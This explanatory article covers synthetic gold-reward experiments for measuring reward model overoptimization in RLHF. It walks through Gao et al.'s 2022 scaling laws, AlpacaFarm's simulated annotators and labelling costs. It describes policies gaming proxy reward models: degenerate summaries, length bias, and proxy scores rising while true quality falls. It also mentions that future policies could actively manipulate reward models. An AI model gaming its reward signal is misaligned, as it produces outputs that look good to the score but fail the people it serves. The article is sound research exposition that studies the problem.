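# Synthetic Gold-Reward Experiments for Studying Reward Model Overoptimization

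## What is a synthetic gold-reward experiment?

A synthetic gold-reward experiment measures how far developers can train a language model toward a high automatic score before its answers get worse. The score comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because the prediction is imperfect, hard training against it can raise the score while the answers deteriorate, which researchers call overoptimization. Measuring overoptimization directly requires new human judgments for every trained model. In the synthetic version, a large reward model, the gold model, replaces the people. It labels the training data for a smaller reward model, the proxy, and later scores the answers of language models trained against the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design at OpenAI, and studies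 from autumn 2026 still follow it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The setup imitates reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a model that only continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, et al., 2022) describes RLHF in three steps.

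First, contractors (about 40 over the whole project) wrote good answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model that writes the answers.

Next comes the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and a language model with a single number as its output learned to predict the winner of each pair. Call that number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a labeler prefers one response to another is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

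$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice, where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

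A pair has a loss of 0.05 when the model scores the preferred response 3 points higher, and 3.05 when the scores are swapped. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and researchers have to fix the zero point by convention.

The last step optimizes the policy against the reward model, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and PPO makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely, while a clipping rule limits how much one update can change. Most implementations subtract a penalty for drifting away from the initial policy:

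$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the current policy, π_init is the initial policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_init. The average of the logarithm over the current policy's answers is the KL divergence of π from π_init. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. No person reads the answers during this step.

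Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize that involves no further training. It draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. This takes n times the computation for each answer, but it can compete with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, best-of-64 did better than the version trained by reinforcement learning.

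### Why a learned score can mislead

Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's score is such a measure. It tracks human preference reasonably well on the kind of text the labelers compared, but optimization moves the policy toward other kinds of text. Answer length is the standard example. If longer answers won most of the comparisons, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where readers benefit. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues did favor length in this way. When a human editor improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

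*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that the law is a warning and does not hold for every reward model. Much depends on which outputs the reward model scores wrongly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a toy policy that has only five possible outputs, so every quantity can be computed exactly. The policy starts with a true reward of 0.3085. One proxy overrates two outputs that are poor and initially rare. Selecting for that proxy first raises the true reward to about 0.680, then lowers it toward 0.100 as the policy converges on one of the overrated outputs. A different proxy has the same maximum error, 0.9, but on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

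Stiennon and colleagues observed the rise and fall with human raters two years before the synthetic setup existed. They trained a range of summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the predicted ones, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The summaries from an overoptimized policy are barely English, and those for posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a work password all contain the phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

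That single curve for one reward model shows that the effect exists, but not whether a larger reward model or more labels would postpone the decline, or by how much. Answering those questions systematically requires many such curves, which are expensive to measure with human judges. The true objective is human judgment, so each new policy writes answers that nobody has judged yet, and the researcher has to pay for new judgments. The standard error of a win rate near one half is roughly 0.5/√N for N comparisons, so measuring a single policy's rate to a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons. Gao and colleagues gave this expense as the reason others had often observed the effect but nobody had carefully measured it.

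### The recipe, step by step

They solved this by defining the truth as the output of a model, since a model can judge any number of answers at little cost. The steps below follow one prompt through such an experiment, with invented scores. The prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Response A explains in two sentences that starch recrystallizes faster at fridge temperatures. Response B is a long bulleted list that wrongly blames dry air and ends with a summary.

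1. Choose a gold model and freeze it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used one with 7 billion parameters against proxies of at most 1.3 billion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, set a 70-billion-parameter gold model against proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The difference in size is deliberate. Coste and colleagues explain it as a way to simulate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter gold model gives way to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano once the proxies reach about 3 billion parameters, since the gold model has to be the more capable of the two.

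2. Sample response pairs. The initial policy answers each prompt at least twice. For the bread prompt it writes A and B. Aouad and colleagues drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split them into 300 pairs per prompt.

3. Label the pairs. The gold model scores A at 0.9 and B at −0.1, so the label says that A wins. This is a hard label, which always names the response with the higher gold score. Some experiments instead draw the label at random from the Bradley–Terry probability, and A would then win 73% of the time.

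4. Train the proxy on the labels with the loss given above. The training data record only that A beat B; the gold scores stay hidden. At the start the proxy scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.6, which gives A a 40% chance of winning and a loss of 0.91. After training on the whole dataset the scores are 0.3 and 0.5 and the loss is 0.80. The proxy has improved on this pair and still has it the wrong way round, because in most other pairs the longer and tidier answer did win. Such errors are common: the proxies of Coste and colleagues reached 60 to 75% accuracy on validation pairs.

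5. Optimize the policy against the proxy alone. Suppose that best-of-2 sampling draws A and B again: it returns B, whose proxy score is higher. PPO would give B the larger reward, 0.5 against 0.3 before any KL penalty, and so make answers like B more likely.

6. Score the optimized policy's answers with both models, after putting their scores on a common scale (the numbers here are already on one). A random pick between A and B has an average score of 0.4 from either model. The pick made with the proxy has a proxy score of 0.5 and a gold score of −0.1, so the proxy score has gone up by 0.1 and the gold score has gone down by 0.5. On most prompts, with mild optimization, the two models agree and both scores rise, which is why the experiment averages over hundreds of prompts or more.

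7. Plot both averages against optimization pressure, usually measured as the KL divergence from the initial policy, and repeat the last two steps with larger n or longer training. The vertical distance between the curves is the proxy–gold gap. Overoptimization begins where the gold curve turns down while the proxy curve is still climbing.

In Aouad and colleagues' formulation, the policy maximizes the expected proxy reward subject to a limit K on its KL divergence from the initial policy, and R(K) is the gold reward that the resulting policy earns. R(K) is the gold curve in the last step, and in the 2022 experiment it rose at first roughly like the square root of K and then declined.

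The gold score does not always decline. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the recipe with small open models, two gold models with averaged scores, and reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. The gold score levelled off and stayed level, which they attribute to the KL penalty. By the end of training, 41 to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. This is hardly overoptimization on the strict definition, because the gold score did not fall, but the proxy–gold gap was still large.

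### Proxy against gold, and gold against human intent

The plot shows how far the proxy departs from the gold model. This difference corresponds to the gap in ordinary RLHF between a reward model and the labelers whose choices it learned from, which is the part of the problem that the synthetic setup reproduces. The plot does not measure how far the gold model departs from what people actually want, an omission that Gao and colleagues called the main limitation of their work.

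The experiment can miss an error that the gold and proxy models share. In the bread example, suppose the gold model also gave extra credit for bulleted lists and scored B at 1.5. The label would then mark B as better, the proxy would learn to score B higher, and best-of-2 would return B. Both scores would rise and the plot would show successful optimization, even though the person who asked would get a wrong explanation of why bread goes stale.

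A gold model can depart from human intent for several reasons. It is a learned predictor and makes errors of its own. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, an October 2026 study of story writing, trains its gold evaluator on preferences inferred from Reddit votes and describes the result as a "learned anchor" rather than an independent measure of human writing quality. The human data used to train a gold model are also imperfect. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and because they had not written the prompts, they had to guess what users meant. Labelers can also reward an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

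Some experimenters now check the gold model against an independent judge. Wang and colleagues used two models from a family unrelated to their policies to compare 444 pairs of responses. These judges agreed with the gold score on 85.4% and 86.4% of the pairs. This makes it less likely that the gold score is a quirk of one model family, but the judges are still language models and could share preferences that people don't have. For systems that people will use, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for held-out human judgments alongside adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

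## What did the first experiment of this kind do and find?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their study in October 2022 and presented a lightly revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2023. They measured how the gold score changes during optimization, and how that change depends on the proxy's size, the number of preference labels, the policy's size and the KL penalty. Their main result is two short formulas, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning, that give the gold score as a function of KL divergence.

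### Models, data and scale

Gao and colleagues reused the InstructGPT setting, so the prompts were a broad mix of written instructions and every model belonged to the GPT-3 family. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, after the team excluded two smaller ones that predicted the labels barely better than chance. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, except in one comparison with a 6-billion-parameter policy.

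The team used the gold model to assign hard labels to 100,000 pairs of responses. They held out 10% of the pairs to measure each proxy's loss on unseen data, leaving 90,000 for training. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. The PPO runs used mostly default settings, and all but one set had no KL penalty. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 draws correspond to about 5.9 nats.

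Before comparing scores, the researchers shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average. They also rescaled the proxy scores, because training on hard labels distorts them.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote the answers, and a proxy with 12 million parameters picked among them:

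| Draws (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels, or perhaps clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only go up as n grows, since a larger sample offers more answers to choose from. The gold score rises and falls, and a trend appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, and the experiment treats that ranking as correct.

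### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues wrote their formulas in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling the average gold score R follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it follows

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, β sets how fast the gains erode. In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the gold score first rises with d, while in the reinforcement-learning formula it is the gold score at d = 1. Aouad and colleagues later gave a reason for using the square root. They showed that if the gold scores of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the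 initial one can gain more than σ√(2K).

Both curves rise and then fall, and setting the derivative to zero gives the turning point. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Hence

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

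The original paper labels a plot of predicted maximum scores α/2β, but under the formula that is where the peak lies, and its height is α²/4β.

If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n (illustrative values, not from the study), the gold score peaks at 0.80 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or roughly best-of-147. Best-of-4 scores 0.51, best-of-1,000 scores 0.76, and best-of-60,000 scores 0.53, so increasing sampling 60-fold from 1,000 loses more than a quarter of the peak gain. The gold score would return to its starting level at d = 4.

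For reinforcement learning, illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 put the peak at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of 0.90. The score returns to zero at d ≈ 12.2, which is e times the distance of the peak, so the decline is slower than in best-of-n. The peak's location is very sensitive to β because β sits inside an exponent. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106. A small error in the fitted β could therefore badly mislead a developer about when to stop.

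### How well the formulas predict

A formula with two free coefficients can fit many hump-shaped curves, so the team tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They had chosen it from results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the new gold scores accurately. This is the best evidence in the study that the formula is more than a convenient description. However, the new data increased the maximum d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

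The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the low-KL part of their runs and compared its extrapolation with the rest, but they chose its form after seeing data from the higher-KL part. It also cannot be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes this problem, but the resulting curve extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), but it needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had a small γ, which makes the curve almost the same as the logarithmic one.

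The team could not find a formula for the proxy score that they trusted for extrapolation. The proxy score looks almost like a straight line in d and seems eventually to grow roughly in proportion to it, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n results poorly because the real curve bends slightly. When the team used the gold formulas instead, the fits had a much lower β and systematically underestimated the proxy score at higher KL. The study can therefore predict the gold score better than the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

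### Proxy size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the team could hold α constant across all proxy sizes and vary only β. These trends let them predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

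More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Chance-level loss is log 2, about 0.693, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons reached only 0.686 on held-out pairs. With 8,000 comparisons, the loss fell to 0.655. To check whether the proxies had too few training steps, the team ran four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. The loss was 0.684 and the gold score after optimization did not change, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more passes over the same ones.

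Larger proxies did not cross this threshold noticeably earlier. Gao and colleagues wrote that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an artifact of their setup. They also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but found only weak evidence for this. α and β did not follow a clean trend with the amount of data either. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law relating the gain to the amount of data. In it, the gain grows with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence.

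Policy size mattered less than the team had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The result held with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one. The team hypothesized that a larger policy is mainly a better model of the human demonstrations and applies no extra pressure to the proxy. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

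Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization, so the two formulas should not be compared at equal d. The two methods' results look more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Even then, reinforcement learning had a larger proxy–gold gap at first and later reached a higher peak gold score.

In runs where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, not on the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalized run early. This is compatible with the plateau that Wang and colleagues saw in 2026, since the gold score stops changing when the policy stops moving. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a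 given KL divergence, which widened the proxy–gold gap, so the team switched it off in all other runs.

In the comments on a forum post about the paper, Gao and colleagues said they were less confident in the penalty result than in their others, because it had changed with the training settings. A reader there pointed out that a penalized and an unpenalized policy with equal gold scores must still differ, since their proxy scores differ. A guess offered in reply was that a penalized run takes many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and the extra steps may exploit the proxy in some further way.

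### Why the gold score falls

To explain the shape of the curves, the team used a classification from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can separate it from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. Responses with a high proxy score tend to have a high gold score and also a lucky draw of noise, so their gold score is on average lower than the proxy score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score x̂ is

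$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is the ordinary regression slope of X on X + Z. Because the noise Z is independent of X, the covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X), and dividing this by the variance of X + Z gives the fraction. Gao and colleagues also proved an approximate version for noise that is small and bounded but not normal.

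With both averages at zero, Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. A response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.6, and a response with a proxy score of 3 has 2.4. Noisier proxies give a smaller fraction, but the fraction is always positive, so the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Since the measured gold score fell, either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions or some other effect caused the drop.

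Breaking the assumptions can make the gold score fall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined noise that is still independent of the gold score but heavy-tailed, so extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A very high proxy score then mostly reflects extreme noise. As the proxy score threshold for selecting responses rises, the expected gold score eventually falls back to the initial policy's average. It does not go below that average, because a response with a higher gold score is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as one with a lower gold score. If the tails are light enough and gold scores have no upper bound, the expected gold score instead grows without limit.

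The curves fitted in 2022 fall below the starting level if extended far enough, which independent noise cannot explain, whether its tails are heavy or light. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. The scores of one were approximately normal on text from a chat model, and the other gave a similar result on random strings of tokens. This makes heavy tails a less likely cause, although a light-tailed score does not prove that the error is light-tailed. They think real reward models probably violate the independence assumption.

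The team attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which that assumption fails once optimization has moved the responses away from the kind the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Unlike random noise, this error grows with optimization and can outweigh the true gains.

On this basis, Gao and colleagues interpreted the two coefficients. The proxy score rises roughly linearly in d, and the gold score starts out rising with a lower slope, α, so they took the difference between the slopes to be the regressional effect. They attributed β mostly to the extremal effect, and took its decline in larger proxies as a sign that these models are more robust to unfamiliar text. This interpretation is plausible, but the team ran no experiment that changed the noise while holding the shift in responses fixed, or the reverse.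 When a reader of the forum post doubted that the effects separate so neatly, the reply was that only noise meeting the formula's assumptions separates cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For instance, informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. The team expected this effect to look the same as regressional Goodhart in their experiment. Adversarial Goodhart would require a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and they judged the models of 2022 too weak for that. They warned that their formulas may break down for policies that can do it.

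### Limits the team named

All the curves come from one environment, the InstructGPT prompts, although the team had seen visually similar results with WebGPT. They mostly kept the default PPO settings, and other settings might produce different trends. They studied two optimization methods, but not others such as beam search and steering a model's output during generation. They used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict how repeatedly retraining the proxy would help, but did not run that experiment.

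In the ICML version, Gao and colleagues add that a synthetic experiment can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. A proxy with half the gold model's parameters may nearly copy it, while a reward model of that size trained on human labels would still miss much of what people care about. Their largest proxy had 3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6 billion, so some of the robustness credited to large proxies may come from the small difference in size.

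In their forum post, Gao and colleagues wrote that the gap between the labels and human intent, which the experiment leaves out, plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

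## What does replacing human labellers save?

Replacing human labellers saves the most in evaluation, because every optimized policy writes new answers that somebody has to judge. Gao and colleagues wrote that an overoptimization study needs so many judgments because the effects are small and fitting a formula to a curve takes many measurements.

### How many comparisons one study needs

Suppose judges compare each policy's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. By the standard-error formula given earlier, estimating a win rate near 50% to within ±2 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or about 2,400, comparisons per policy. A curve with 10 checkpoints therefore requires 24,000 comparisons. Repeating the curve for nine proxy sizes brings the total to 216,000 for one optimization method, and studying both best-of-n and reinforcement learning doubles it.

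Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy whose answers score 0.1 below the reference answers wins 47.5% of comparisons, so an interval of ±2 points barely excludes 50%. Two checkpoints are harder to tell apart, because both win rates have sampling error, which makes the interval for their difference √2 times as wide, or about ±2.8 points. A decline of 0.1 between them could easily go unnoticed. Halving the intervals takes four times as many comparisons, or about 860,000.

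The proxies' training labels add less to the cost, because the 2022 study used one set of 100,000 pairs for every proxy. A gold model also reduces the number of judgments needed, because it returns a score rather than only a win or a loss. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a fall of 0.1 from a known baseline.

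### Simulated annotators beside paid ones

Cheap judgments are useful only if they lead to the same conclusions as human judgments. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by running the same training methods with judgments from paid crowdworkers and from language models. Its simulated annotators were commercial models prompted to pick the better of two answers, whereas a gold-reward experiment uses a single reward model to score each answer.

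The team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 demonstrations. The resulting initial policy wrote two answers to each of 10,000 instructions, and simulated and human annotators both labeled the pairs. The team trained policies on each set of labels and measured how often their answers to 805 other instructions beat those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of similar quality. Each kind of annotator judged the policies trained on its own labels.

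For the human side, the team recruited 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own judgments more than 70% of the time. The 10,000 training labels cost $3,000 once, and evaluating each further model cost $242. (Those human labels also produced the 7-billion-parameter reward model that Coste and colleagues later used as their gold model.)

The simulated pool had 13 annotators: five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. Their prompts differed in format and examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts asked for a preference for long or for short answers. The team shuffled the order of the answers because the models tended to favor whichever came first. For the training labels, they also flipped 25% of the choices at random to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators. They did this by replacing half the judgments with random choices,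 which are wrong half the time. Because the random choices cost nothing, this halved the price from $12 to $6 per 1,000 pairs, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

Without the flips, the pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, about as often as a fourth person did (66%), although people did not agree with one another very often. The pool and the people also both favored longer answers and answers containing lists. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the pool 64%. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%.

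The two pipelines ranked the methods almost identically:

| Policy | Win rate, simulated pipeline | Win rate, human pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7% | 44.3% |
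| Fine-tuning on the winner of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The Spearman correlation between the human and simulated rankings, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.94 for the team's own models. It is below 1 only because the two supervised models, which are next to each other in the ranking, swap places. Including outside models such as GPT-4 raises the correlation to 0.98, but some of those are easy to rank. Untuned LLaMA 7B, for example, comes last with both human and simulated annotators. Only four of the six policies in the table learned from preference labels, which is a small sample for validating a simulator. The win rates also differed. PPO's was 8 points lower in simulation, and ChatGPT beat Davinci003 in 61.4% of simulated comparisons but only 52.9% of human ones. As a result, people ranked the PPO policy above ChatGPT, but the simulated annotators ranked it below.

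Overoptimization appeared in both pipelines. As PPO ran longer, or as n in best-of-n grew, the proxy score kept rising while the win rate rose and then fell. When the team replaced the noisy pool of simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt, whose judgments varied much less, the win rate kept rising. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human result. The single prompt agreed with people about as often as the pool did, so agreement with people does not guarantee that a simulated annotator will reproduce overoptimization.

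Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to variability. When they compared one judgment with the majority of three others from the same source, the two differed 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for the single prompt. Further tests showed that the random flips mattered most. The 13 annotators produced no decline without flips, and the team chose a flip rate of 25% because it was the lowest they tested that produced one. The simulated decline is therefore partly a result of tuning, which makes it weaker evidence than if the team had fixed the noise level beforehand. Gao and colleagues also found a decline with noiseless labels, using proxies smaller than their gold model, so noise is not the only possible cause.

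Training settings chosen in the simulator did not carry over to human labels. The KL penalty that worked for PPO was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, so a developer who copied the simulated value would have used a penalty ten times too weak. Dubois and colleagues attribute the gap to a change in the scale of the proxy scores, from which the penalty is subtracted. Random label flips can change that scale. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, a well-calibrated proxy never gives an answer more than a 75% chance of winning, so the scores of two answers differ by at most log 3, or about 1.1.

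Policies trained on the simulated labels also performed worse than policies trained on human ones. The PPO policy trained on labels from the noisy pool won 43% of comparisons judged by people, slightly below the 44% of the initial policy and well below the 55% of PPO trained on human labels. PPO trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. The noise that made the simulator more realistic made its labels worse for training. All these results come from one base model and fairly simple, single-turn instructions.

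### Prices in 2026

The price gap between human and AI labels has probably widened since 2023. In *Lecture 7*, Nathan Lambert, who writes a textbook and teaches a course on RLHF, estimates that one human preference label costs $1 to more than $10, while AI feedback costs less than one cent. He adds that human labor costs stay roughly flat while models get cheaper.

A reward model on rented hardware costs even less. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-center chip, to generate 12.5 million answers (12,500 for each of 1,000 prompts) and score them with the proxy and the gold model. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $1.60 per hour in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the A100. At that price, the whole job would cost about $1,120, or 18 cents per 1,000 pairs of answers.

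Applied to the 216,000 comparisons above, these prices give:

| Judge | Price per 1,000 comparisons | Price of 216,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Human labelers, 2026 estimate | $1,000 to over $10,000 | $216,000 to over $2.1 million |
| Crowdworkers, 2023 | $300 | $65,000 |
| Pool of 13 simulated annotators, 2023 | $12 | $2,600 |
| AI feedback, 2026 estimate | under $10 | under $2,200 |
| 7-billion-parameter gold model, rented chips | $0.18 | $39 |

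The last row includes the cost of generating the answers, which the other rows leave out. That row's total would rise with a larger gold model. A 70-billion-parameter model, like the one Aouad and colleagues used, needs roughly ten times as much arithmetic per answer, which suggests a price nearer $2 per 1,000 comparisons. The human estimate may be too high for simple comparisons, since it is for data that companies buy to train their models. But even at the 2023 crowdworker price, human comparisons cost more than a thousand times as much as the small gold model's.

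Human labels also take time to arrange. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a smaller contract with a data vendor that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems.

Cheap labels make it possible to buy more comparisons, which reduces sampling error but not bias, such as a judge's consistent preference for the wrong answer. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisier but less biased than synthetic data. Lambert also writes that academic studies find synthetic preference data perform about as well as human data, but that leading AI companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

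### What remains expensive

Replacing human labellers does not reduce the cost of generating the answers. With best-of-n sampling, that cost grows exponentially with KL divergence, because the divergence is approximately log n − 1 and each additional nat multiplies n by about 2.7. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 answers per prompt, or 8.4 nats, because of limited computing power. At the same speed and rental price, reaching 10 nats would take 60,000 answers per prompt and about 3,400 GPU hours, which would cost $5,400. Reaching 12 nats would take about 25,000 GPU hours and cost $40,000.

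Researchers reduce this cost by reusing one pool of answers for every value of n. They sort the N answers to a prompt by proxy score, from lowest to highest, and estimate the average gold score of best-of-n as

$$\hat{R}_n = w_n g_n + w_{n+1}\, g_{n+1} + \dots + w_N g_N, \qquad w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

where g_i is the gold score of the answer with the i-th lowest proxy score. The weight w_i is the probability that this answer has the highest proxy score in a random group of n answers from the pool. With three answers and n = 2, the top answer has weight 2/3, the middle one 1/3 and the lowest zero. A pool of 12,500 therefore gives the whole curve up to best-of-12,500, but it requires a gold score for every answer, 12.5 million of them in this case, which is practical only with an automatic judge. The estimate is noisiest at the largest n, where it depends on a single answer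 per prompt. That is also where overoptimization is most likely to appear.

PPO does not need such large pools, but each new proxy or penalty setting requires another training run. Dubois and colleagues found that performance peaked after 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on a machine with eight A100s. At $1.60 per GPU hour, each run costs at most about $26.

Rental prices also vary widely. IntuitionLabs cites a median on-demand price of $7.89 per hour for the H100, the A100's successor, on the largest public clouds. At that price, 700 hours would cost about $5,500, although the newer chip should need fewer hours.

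### A judge that does not change

A frozen gold model's score for a given answer does not change over time, so a researcher can add a new proxy to an old set of curves without rescoring the old policies. Human preferences, however, drift during and after labeling and depend on context and framing, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*. If new raters scored a new policy lower than the old ones, the researcher could not tell whether the policy was worse or the raters were stricter unless the new raters also judged the old policies.

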